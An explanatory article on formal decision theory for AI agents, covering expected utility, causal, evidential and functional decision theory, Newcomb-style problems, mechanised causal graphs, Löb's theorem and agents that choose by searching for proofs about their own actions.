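# Formal decision theory for AI agents: proving how a system will choose

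## What it takes to prove a claim about a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and what it wants. Formal decision theory for AI agents is a small branch of it, close to mathematical logic and computer science. Researchers in this branch write the agent as a program or a mathematical function, describe its surroundings just as exactly, and then try to prove which option the agent takes. They usually study a decision rule, which is a procedure that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and options and returns a choice.

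Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about versions of the claim "a rational agent would cooperate with its copy", partly because its words are imprecise. "Rational" does not specify a decision rule. "Copy" could mean a program with identical code, a program that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that acts the same way 98% of the time. "Would" is even harder to define, because a deterministic program does only one thing and the claim requires comparing that with a world in which the same program does something else.

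To turn the claim into a theorem, one has to fix four things:

- the agent, as source code or as a function from inputs to outputs;
- the environment, including the code of any other agents in it and the rule that turns everyone's actions into payoffs;
- the set of options, meaning the outputs that count as actions;
- the proof system, meaning the axioms and rules of inference that a proof may use.

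The result has the form "given these definitions, program A returns *cooperate*", and a computer can check the proof line by line. The proof establishes what A does, but judging whether A does well requires comparing its payoffs with those of other programs in the same environment. The proof also covers only the system as described, so its value depends on how accurate the description is.

### Why anyone wanted proofs

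The research programme began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. On 23 December 2014, MIRI published "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", a technical agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the agenda and six supporting papers, one of them on decision theory. MIRI later renamed the agenda to distinguish it from a second one about machine learning, and "agent foundations", a phrase from the new title, became a common label for this kind of work.

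Researchers wanted proofs because they distrusted testing. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued that a system smarter than its programmers will meet situations and find strategies its programmers never imagined, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. The paper's example is a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator circuit. The resulting circuit used the circuit board's printed tracks as a crude radio to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution.

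In addition to tests, Soares and Fallenstein wanted an exact statement of the problem that the system is supposed to solve. They compared the situation to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the whole tree of moves and works backwards from the ends. Nobody can run that search, but practical chess programs approximate it. In their companion paper on decision theory, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein call for a similar procedure for choice in general. It would take a description of an environment and an agent inside it and identify the best action, even if no computer could run it.

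Soares and Fallenstein granted the objection that engineers have often built things before understanding them, but argued only that understanding should come first where mistakes can kill people. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) invites working mathematicians to join the research programme, and the first topic he offers is a game between two programs that can read each other's source code.

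### Expected utility

Most of decision theory starts from expected utility. Suppose an option L leads to outcome O₁ with probability p₁, to O₂ with probability p₂, and so on, and let u be a function that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of L is the probability-weighted average

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

and the rule is to take the option with the highest average. Why an average, and where do the numbers come from? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered in 1944 with a theorem about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to a finite set of outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, the theorem rests on four axioms:

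- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so after one mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

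An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

The proof constructs the utility function u directly. The best outcome gets the value 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome x in between, u(x) is the probability α at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble with chance α of the best outcome and 1 − α of the worst. For example, if someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble. This reduces any lottery to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes,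 in which the chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility.

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalised the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. This meant settling details that textbooks leave loose. Li split independence into one clause for strict preference and one for indifference, and proved that the pair is equivalent to the usual single statement. The theorem is therefore beyond reasonable doubt, but its axioms are still open to question. In a well-known example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, yet prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Holding both preferences violates independence.

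A bigger gap for predicting choices is that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem ranks options with given probabilities, and real options don't come with probabilities attached. Two later theories fill this gap. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and the agent averages over the states using one set of probabilities P(s), the same for every act. One of Savage's axioms is plausible only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory drops that requirement and uses P(s | a), the probability of the state given that the agent performs act a. The two formulas agree when the agent learns nothing about the state of the world from choosing an act. They can differ when something in the environment resembles the agent or predicts it.

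### A copy and a predictor

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). The payoffs here, with the row player's first, are:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. If both players reason that way, they get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

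Now let the opponent be an exact copy of the agent, running the same deterministic program on the same input. Two decision rules dominate the literature, and they disagree about this case. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by its effects. The agent's move has no effect on the copy's move, so under CDT the agent gives the copy some fixed probability p of cooperating and compares

- cooperating: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1
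- defecting: 3p + 0·(1 − p) = 3p

Defection scores 1 more than cooperation for every value of p. Both copies make this calculation, defect, and get 0. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which grows out of Jeffrey's formula, judges an act by what it is evidence for. Given that the agent cooperates, the copy certainly cooperates too, and the payoff is 2. Given that the agent defects, the payoff is 0, so an agent following EDT cooperates.

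The copy does not have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent that matches the agent's move 90% of the time. With the payoffs above, the evential value of cooperating is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, and that of defecting is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Cooperating has the higher evidential value whenever the match rate is above two in three, so the rules can choose different moves even when the opponent is a fairly poor imitation of the agent.

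Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, uses a predictor instead of the copy. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

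Under CDT, the choice cannot change what is already in the box. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so the agent takes both. Under EDT, the choice is evidence about the forecast. If we read the record as 99% accuracy for either choice, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one. With these payoffs, EDT favours one box at any accuracy above 50.05%. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the game against one's twin and Newcomb's problem are the same decision problem. The arithmetic supports this because in both, one act is better by a fixed amount whatever the other party has done, while the other act is correlated with the larger prize.

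Defenders of CDT know that their agents leave Newcomb's problem with less money, but they usually answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that anyone can invent a problem that pays people for choosing badly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards the predicted act, so an agent that reliably takes one box gets the million whatever its reasons. They propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent judges an act by what would follow if its decision procedure returned that act.

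EDT does well on these two problems but not on others. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI system that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the system's choice perfectly from its code. The researcher writes to ask for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and the system will refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence of a loss of $100 million and refusing is evidence of a loss of $150 million, so a system that follows EDT pays. But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. A system that pays gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, so it loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for a system that refuses.

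An agent's preferences alone do not always determine what it will choose. Suppose an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can rewrite its own code and is about to be copied and matched against the copy. Before the copying, CDT favours a rewrite that makes the agent cooperate, because both later programs will then cooperate, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. After the copying, a rewrite affects only one of the two programs, so CDT favours leaving the code alone. The agent's preferences are the same at both times, but what it treats as the consequence of an act changes, and expected utility theory does not specify what that should be. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that maximising expected utility picks out a best action only when combined with a method for working out what would happen under acts that the agent does not take.

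### Agents inside the world they reason about

Copies and predictors of an agent can exist because the agent is part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent embedded in *Embedded Agents* (2018), the first of a series of MIRI posts that they later collected as *Embedded Agency* (2019). The post contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function from the buttons he presses to the pixels he sees. He is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to improve.

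The standard mathematical picture of choice, which fits Alexei, is to find the action a that maximises f(a), where f gives the result of each action. Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends this picture to a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment at once. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which an embedded agent such as Emmy differs: it has no well-defined channels for input and output, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. These differences are related. For example, an environment much larger than the agent has room for copies of it, and copies make it unclear which physical events count as the agent's output.

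Emmy does not have the function f. Her action is a fact about the world, and if she is sufficiently well informed, she may know that fact before she acts. EDT then breaks down, because it uses the probability of an outcome given an act, which is P(outcome and act) divided by P(act). If Emmy knows that she will not perform the act, both numbers are zero and the ratio is undefined. Jeffrey's theory has the same limit. It ranks only propositions to which the agent gives a probability above zero, so an agent that is certain of its own choice cannot rank the alternatives.

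Leaving the agent slightly unsure of what it will do removes the division by zero, but it can still produce wrong answers. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a mediocre action and will take the best one only if a cosmic ray strikes its hardware. If it takes the best action, its hardware is probably faulty, and it would pay a lot to have itself reset, so the best action looks bad. The conditional probability is well defined, but it is the wrong quantity to use because it reflects what might lead the agent to take the action as well as what the action would bring about. CDT avoids conditioning on the action, but it treats the action as something set from outside the world, which is how Alexei sees his buttons.

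### Arithmetic about programs

A proof about what a program does needs a formal language that can express facts about programs. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. PA's sentences concern only numbers, addition and multiplication, but a program is a finite string of symbols, so a number can serve as its code, and the same holds for the complete record of a run. PA can therefore express "n codes a run of program A that ends with output C" as a property of numbers. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. One can write a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly if the ball lands in the top chute. When a program halts, each step in the finite record of its run can be checked in PA, so PA proves every true sentence of the form "A returns C".

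To state the game against a copy in this language, let A() be the output of program A, and let U() be the payoff in the table above when both players choose A(). By substitution alone, PA proves "if A() = C then U() = 2" and "if A() = D then U() = 0". These conditionals include the link between the copies' choices, which the causal calculation leaves out. But A() has only one value, so one of the conditionals has a false premise, and it is far from obvious how an agent can safely use such conditionals to choose.

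Proofs are also finite strings, so they have codes. "Some number codes a PA proof of φ" is a sentence of arithmetic, which logicians abbreviate □φ. It is easy to confuse with PA ⊢ φ, which means "PA proves φ". Levine explains that □φ can be a line in a PA proof, while PA ⊢ φ is a statement from outside PA that a proof exists. An agent that reasons in PA about other reasoners can use only □φ.

Soundness is the property of a proof system that everything it proves is true. Nearly every mathematician believes that PA is sound, and theorems about agents that search for proofs often assume it, at least for sentences about the outputs of the programs concerned. If PA is sound, then the sentence □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ") is true for every φ. One might expect PA to prove all these harmless-looking sentences. It does not, and the exact extent of the failure is Löb's theorem:

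If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ" (□φ → φ), then PA proves φ. PA can therefore prove that it is reliable about a sentence only when it can prove the sentence itself. When φ is "0 = 1", □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. This is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

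Gödel constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and showed that it is true but that PA does not prove it. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, whether a sentence B is true if PA proves it equivalent to □B. Nothing in the sentence seems to settle the question. Three years later Martin Löb showed that PA proves B, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. This follows because PA proves □B → B, which is half of the equivalence.

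A program can be in the same position as Henkin's sentence. Suppose its code runs through all PA proofs in order, looking for a proof that this very program returns C, and returns C if it finds one. The search succeeds, though it may look as if it could equally go on forever. PA can prove from the code that if such a proof exists, the program returns C. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so the proof does exist, and the program finds it and halts. Patrick LaVictoire, who wrote an introduction to the theorem for MIRI, had this kind of self-reference in mind when he explained why the institute's papers kept citing a 1955 result. It arises, he said in a passage quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), when "an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe". The same step applies when FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it,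 plays against a copy of itself.

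## Decision rules written as operations on a causal graph

To compare two acts, an agent needs the probability of each outcome under each act, including the act it does not take. A causal graph is the simplest formal tool for producing these probabilities. The evidential, causal and functional rules average the same payoffs and differ only in the operation they apply to the graph before averaging.

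### Conditioning and intervening

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it, and the probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of these pieces. In Newcomb's problem, let T be the agent's disposition to take one box or two, A the act, and B the content of the opaque box. The disposition influences the act and also, through the predictor's examination of the agent, the box:

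A ← T → B

P(T, A, B) = P(T) · P(A | T) · P(B | T)

The payoff U depends on A and B. There are two ways to work out how likely the box is to be full for a given act a.

Conditioning on a means keeping only the cases in which A = a and rescaling their probabilities so that they add up to 1. The act is then evidence about the disposition, and so about the box:

P(B | A = a) = Σ P(B | T) · P(T | A = a), summed over the values of T

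Intervening, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(A = a), means deleting the factor P(A | T) and setting A to a. On the graph, this erases the arrow from T to A. The disposition keeps its original probability, so the box does too:

P(B | do(A = a)) = Σ P(B | T) · P(T) = P(B)

If x stands for whatever the agent has observed, the two older rules are:

- EDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | A = a, x]
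- CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(A = a), x]

These formulas reproduce the earlier results for Newcomb's problem. EDT favours taking one box, with an expected payoff of $990,000 against $11,000 for taking both, while CDT favours taking both boxes by $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares keep Pearl's operation and move it to a different node. Their graph has a variable F for the output of the agent's decision procedure when it runs on the agent's own probabilities, graph and observations. F is a mathematical fact, like the value of 6288 + 1048, and any number of physical things can depend on it. In Newcomb's problem, F takes the place of the disposition T. It has an arrow to the act, because the agent does what the procedure returns, and an arrow to the prediction, because the predictor has worked out what the procedure returns. The rule is:

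- FDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(F = a)]

Setting F changes both the act and the prediction, so the expected values are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even if it is almost certain that it will take one box and that the million is there. This is because it evaluates taking both boxes by setting F to "two boxes", which also changes the prediction.

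The numbers match those of EDT because intervening on a node without parents gives the same probabilities as conditioning on it. The two rules give different answers when the act and the payoff share some other cause. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT's calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem, so an EDT agent refrains from smoking. FDT's graph has no arrow from F to the cancer, so an FDT agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless recommend that philosophers abandon this example. It requires an agent who doesn't know its own desires, and in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation would disappear. The honest researcher's letter about a possible scandal is a cleaner example of the same difference, since F has no arrow to the scandal and an FDT agent refuses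 to pay.

### Two graphs for one copy

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces the vague word "disposition" with a more systematic notion, the mechanism. Every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, whose value fixes how the variable depends on its other parents. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's rule for making it. In a problem with a single decision, this rule is a policy Π, which assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive. If a predictor has studied the agent, the graph has an arrow from Π to the mechanism of the prediction.

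In the game against a copy, the source code S determines both the agent's policy Π and the copy's policy Π′. The effect of an intervention on Π depends on which of two physical changes it represents. If it changes what the code compiles to only on the agent's own machine, the copy's policy stays the same, and the graph is Π ← S → Π′. If it changes what the code compiles to everywhere, the copy's policy changes too, and the graph has an arrow from Π to Π′. MacDermott and colleagues call the second kind of model logical-causal.

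EDT and CDT give the familiar results on either graph. Conditioning on the agent's own move reveals the code and hence the copy's move, so EDT favours cooperating. Intervening on the agent's move doesn't affect the copy's move, so CDT favours defecting. Intervening on Π in the logical graph also sets the copy's move, so under FDT cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 0. Choosing a whole policy is not enough to get this result, because intervening on Π in the physical graph removes the arrow from S and doesn't affect the copy's move.

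The logical graph is awkward because its arrow runs from the agent to the copy, even though the situation is symmetrical. MacDermott and colleagues mention this in a footnote. They draw the graph from one player's point of view, so the other player would draw the arrow in the opposite direction.

### Six rules

MacDermott and colleagues sort decision rules by two choices. The first is whether the agent conditions (evidential), intervenes in a physical graph (causal) or intervenes in a logical graph (functional). The second is whether the agent selects the decision D and conditions on its observations, which makes the rule updateful, or selects the policy Π without conditioning on them, which makes it updateless. EDT and CDT in their usual forms are updateful, and FDT is updateless.

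The second choice matters when the agent sees something before it acts. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put a million dollars in one of them if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box upon seeing the money there.

| Rule | Operation | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | condition on D and observations | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
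| CDT | intervene on D, condition on observations | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | the same, in a logical graph | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | condition on Π | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | intervene on Π | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | intervene on Π, in a logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in both versions because the predictor examined the agent's policy, which makes the prediction an ordinary physical effect of that policy. Logical causation makes no difference there. Of these problems, FDT and updateless CDT choose differently only in the game against the copy. Updateful FDT was new, as far as MacDermott and colleagues knew, and it works only if the arrow between Π and D is reversed, so that choosing an act changes the rule.

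### Choosing before looking

In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver offers a hitchhiker dying in the desert a lift into the city in exchange for a promise to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying, so an agent that follows CDT or EDT keeps the money. If it knows in the desert that it will do this, it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves.

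If the driver predicts either policy correctly 99% of the time, an agent that pays expects at the start to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one that refuses expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An updateless agent still makes this comparison after it reaches the city, so it pays. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the problem is exactly equivalent to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, although many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes.

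The graph shows why both halves of the definition are necessary. Selecting a policy has no effect if the agent also conditions on being in the city, because the policy can then no longer influence whether it gets there. MacDermott and colleagues also use the graph to remove a paradox. Suppose the predictor forecasts the act, and the agent takes one box exactly when it sees no million. Every forecast is then false, so an accurate predictor is impossible. The act and the forecast depend on each other, which makes a loop. The loop disappears if the prediction depends instead on the policy, for instance on what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

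In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, the payer gets nothing in return, unlike the hitchhiker, who gets a ride for the $1,000. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. When the coin lands tails, an agent that conditions on the result compares −$100 with $0 and refuses. An updateless agent uses the probabilities from before the toss, under which the policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so it pays. The main disagreement about updateless rules is whether paying in this situation is wise.

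### When the predictor is realistic

The statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that what a person should do in a real-life Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works.

In Neal's realistic case, the predictor sorts people by traits such as education or blood pressure, and predicts that each person will do what most people in their category have done before. Such predictions would almost certainly be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to conflict. Participants must also believe that this accuracy applies to them, even given what else they know about themselves. Neal tests this with a predictor that is right 70% of the time and participants who know of a trait that the predictor ignores. If the trait divides people evenly, a participant should still give the predictor a 70% chance of being right. A participant in a 20% minority should lower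 this to about 56%, which is still high enough for EDT and CDT to conflict.

In this case, Neal recommends taking both boxes. Neal argues for this in steps, starting with the smoking lesion, where most people accept the causal answer, then turning to an "impersonal" problem in which the box is full if most of the population takes one box, and finally to Newcomb's problem.

Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, a participant cannot tell whether they are the person or the simulation, and the simulation's choice causes the box to be full or empty. CDT then favours taking one box. Suppose the participant cares only about what the real person receives, and let s be their probability of being the simulation. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 with probability s and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − s, so it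 has the higher expected payoff if s is above about 0.1%. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, choosing at random may be best.

Neal also recommends defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two embezzlers from the same population. Neither has predicted the other individually, and if would-be embezzlers are paired at random, those who cooperate end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who defect. The embezzlers are similar people, not two runs of one program, so the argument does not settle how to play against an exact copy.

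### Nobody knows how to draw the logical graph

Given a graph, everything in the table can be calculated, but obtaining the graph is harder for some rules than for others. For EDT, it is enough to observe similar agents and record their acts and outcomes. For CDT, one can randomly assign acts to similar agents, provided that the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) defines EDT and CDT with structural equations and adds a "personal decision theory". It proves that, under certain assumptions, this theory is optimal as measured by how a population fares when everyone must follow the same rule. The paper's agents each make one binary choice, independently of each other, so it does not cover the game against a copy.

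The corresponding experiment for FDT would make a procedure return an output it does not return, everywhere it runs, which nobody can do. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem, since no one has explained, even in principle, how an agent could learn what it needs to know. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably a substitute, because it needs only observed correlations and seems to disagree with FDT only on problems whose coherence is doubtful, such as the smoking lesion.

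The difficulty goes back to logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a fixed computation returned an output it does not return. A deterministic procedure that returns "one box" on a given input does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. In ordinary logic everything follows from a false premise, and an agent that searches for proofs about its own action can be misled by conditionals with false premises. Yudkowsky and Soares considered asking what would happen if the agent used a different procedure, but the agent would still have to imagine that everyone who predicts the old procedure makes predictions as if it behaved like the new one. They therefore take the graph as an input, and describe finding it from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

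They call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false. But mathematicians don't know that the conjecture is true, while an agent that has already worked out its own output has the harder task of reasoning about what would follow from an output it knows it won't produce.

### Two critics and the replies

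In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published objections from his journal referee report on the paper, several of which concern this gap. If supposing a mathematical falsehood works as it does in a proof by contradiction, then anything follows from the supposition that FDT returns "two boxes", including that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million, and that it contains a round square. If the agent stays certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes, its degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability. It is also unclear what else to hold fixed, such as whether FDT would return different answers in other problems if it returned a different answer in this one. Schwarz wonders why the agent could not instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is at least possible. On a mechanised graph,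 that comes close to treating the policy as an ordinary variable.

His other objections concern what FDT recommends. Suppose a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would save you from ruin. FDT tells you to refuse because agents who refuse are rarely blackmailed, even though you are already being blackmailed. In another case, a man is certain that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them, and he is miserable.

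A commenter, artifax, replied to the post that with perfect predictors the cases where FDT loses cannot occur, and that with imperfect ones they are rarer than the cases where it wins. Schwarz answered that he had imperfect predictors in mind, and agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he would judge the rules by how they do across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them, rather than by that average. He concedes that he cannot prove his test is better.

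William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) argues against FDT with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent, saw it take Right, and so put the bomb in Left, with a note explaining this. Under FDT, the agent should take Left, because if its procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have done the same and there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates a principle that any decision theory should respect, which is that an agent certain of each option's outcome should take the best option.

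Under the original probabilities, a policy of taking Left carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning, while taking Right costs $100 for sure. Left is better unless burning is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Abram Demski uses this comparison in his reply in the comments. He likens an agent that objects once it sees the bomb to a gambler who took excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. He asks anyone who poses a problem to say how agents come to be in it, and he judges policies by how they do across that whole process. Another commenter pointed out that we aren't told what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, its choice was not a response to seeing one, and an updateless agent can take Right.

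MacAskill also objects that most predictors do not run the agent's procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor can do better than chance by asking people where they come from. On the natural reading, FDT then treats the prediction as merely correlated with the agent's choice, so the agent takes both boxes. Neal would welcome that answer, but MacAskill thinks it removes much of the reason for having FDT. Demski accepts that one might want to take both boxes against such a crude predictor.

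A deeper objection is that there may be no fact about which procedure a physical object runs. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours shows none. Whether it computes the same function as ours depends on what the minus sign means in that country. Demski replies that he needs such facts anyway, for example to say which physical systems can suffer, but he agrees that no good account of them exists yet. He also grants that lacking a theory of logical counterfactuals would seem damning if another approach could avoid the problem. He doubts that any can, because an agent that is a program may prove which action it will take, whichever decision rule it follows.

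### An attempt to make FDT operational

The 2026 post *Operationalizing FDT* tries to specify what an FDT agent would actually do. It starts with how Pearl's operation treats observations of an act's effects. This doesn't matter on a physical graph, because an agent can't observe an act's physical effects before performing it. On a logical graph, an agent can observe something downstream of its decision before it acts. The hitchhiker, for example, observes "I am in town" before paying, and that observation is downstream of "my procedure pays". The agent must therefore either keep such observations when it intervenes or forget them, and only an agent that forgets them will pay the driver without a prior commitment.

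Erasing the arrows into the decision is a separate choice. An agent that forgets but keeps the arrows follows a variant of EDT. It pays the driver too, but it also gives in to a logical form of the extortion letter, in which it has found a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. The author is unsure which version is better.

What would it mean for one mathematical fact to cause another? The post's starting point is that a causal graph encodes which variables are independent of each other once one knows the values of certain others. If mathematical facts show such patterns, the patterns might determine the arrows. The post offers three sources for them:

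- The agent's own uncertainty about mathematics. This works only while it does not know the answers, so the agent needs a way to forget them or to return to an earlier state, and the author has no specific proposal for one.
- A logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved statements and revises them as it runs. An earlier step of the run could serve as the state of ignorance.
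- Shared structure in arguments. Two statements count as dependent if, roughly, having a proof of one makes it easier to write a proof of the other. The author would extend this from proofs to heuristic arguments. It has the advantage of working when the agent already knows all the facts.

A commenter objected that the measure in the last idea seems to miss negative dependence, because a proof of one statement can never make another harder to prove. All three ideas also inherit a limitation of ordinary causal graphs, because different graphs can fit the same probabilities but predict different effects of interventions. With only two variables, "my procedure takes one box" and "the million is there", the probabilities fit an arrow in either direction. The author expects real graphs to contain enough other variables to settle the direction of most arrows, but has not proved this.

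Under the recipe, the agent also never updates on its observations, because updating can lead to double counting. Suppose a sleeper wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and is offered a bet at each waking. On some theories of self-location, tails is already twice as likely as heads on waking. If the sleeper also credits one decision with the winnings from both wakings, it will accept odds of 4 to 1 on tails. Refusing to update removes the extra factor of two. It also makes the agent pay in counterfactual mugging, at least when the coin is physical. If the coin is instead a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of π is even, the agent may learn it, and does not forget it because the digit is not downstream of the decision. The agent then refuses to pay, unless a separate rule makes it updateless about mathematics too.

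The recipe starts with an intuitive guess at the causal structure that connects the relevant mathematical facts. The agent then checks the guess against the patterns of independence and revises it until it fits them. The author says a proper formalisation would eliminate the guess. Until then, two people can start from different causal arrows, pass the same checks, and derive different choices for the same agent.

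## An agent that chooses by searching for proofs about its own action

An agent that can read source code might not need a logical graph, because it could prove what follows from each action. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein discuss a rule based on proof search alongside one based on graphs.

The set-up has two programs. The world program U() takes no input and returns a payoff. Wherever something in the world depends on what the agent does, U() calls the agent program A(), which returns an action. A() has access to the source code of both. It can't simply run U() to see what happens, because U() would call A(), which would run U() again, and so on forever. Instead it searches for proofs in PA of sentences of the form

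A() = a → U() = u

and takes the action with the highest proved payoff.

Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) writes Newcomb's problem this way. Let action 1 be taking only the opaque box and action 2 be taking both boxes. The world program has three lines:

- The transparent box contains 1,000.
- The opaque box contains 1,000,000 if A() = 1, and otherwise 0.
- Return the contents of the opaque box if A() = 1, and the contents of both boxes if not.

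The second line is the prediction and the third is the act. From this text, without using the definition of A(), PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000". An agent that compares these two sentences takes one box, without having been told that the predictor runs a copy of it. The agent could still find both sentences if someone rewrote U() as a different program that PA can prove equivalent.

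The weak point is again the false premise, because "A() = a → U() = u" is true for every payoff u when A() does not return a. If PA can prove which action the agent takes, it can also prove all of these useless sentences, and the agent may find one of them before it finds a sensible one.

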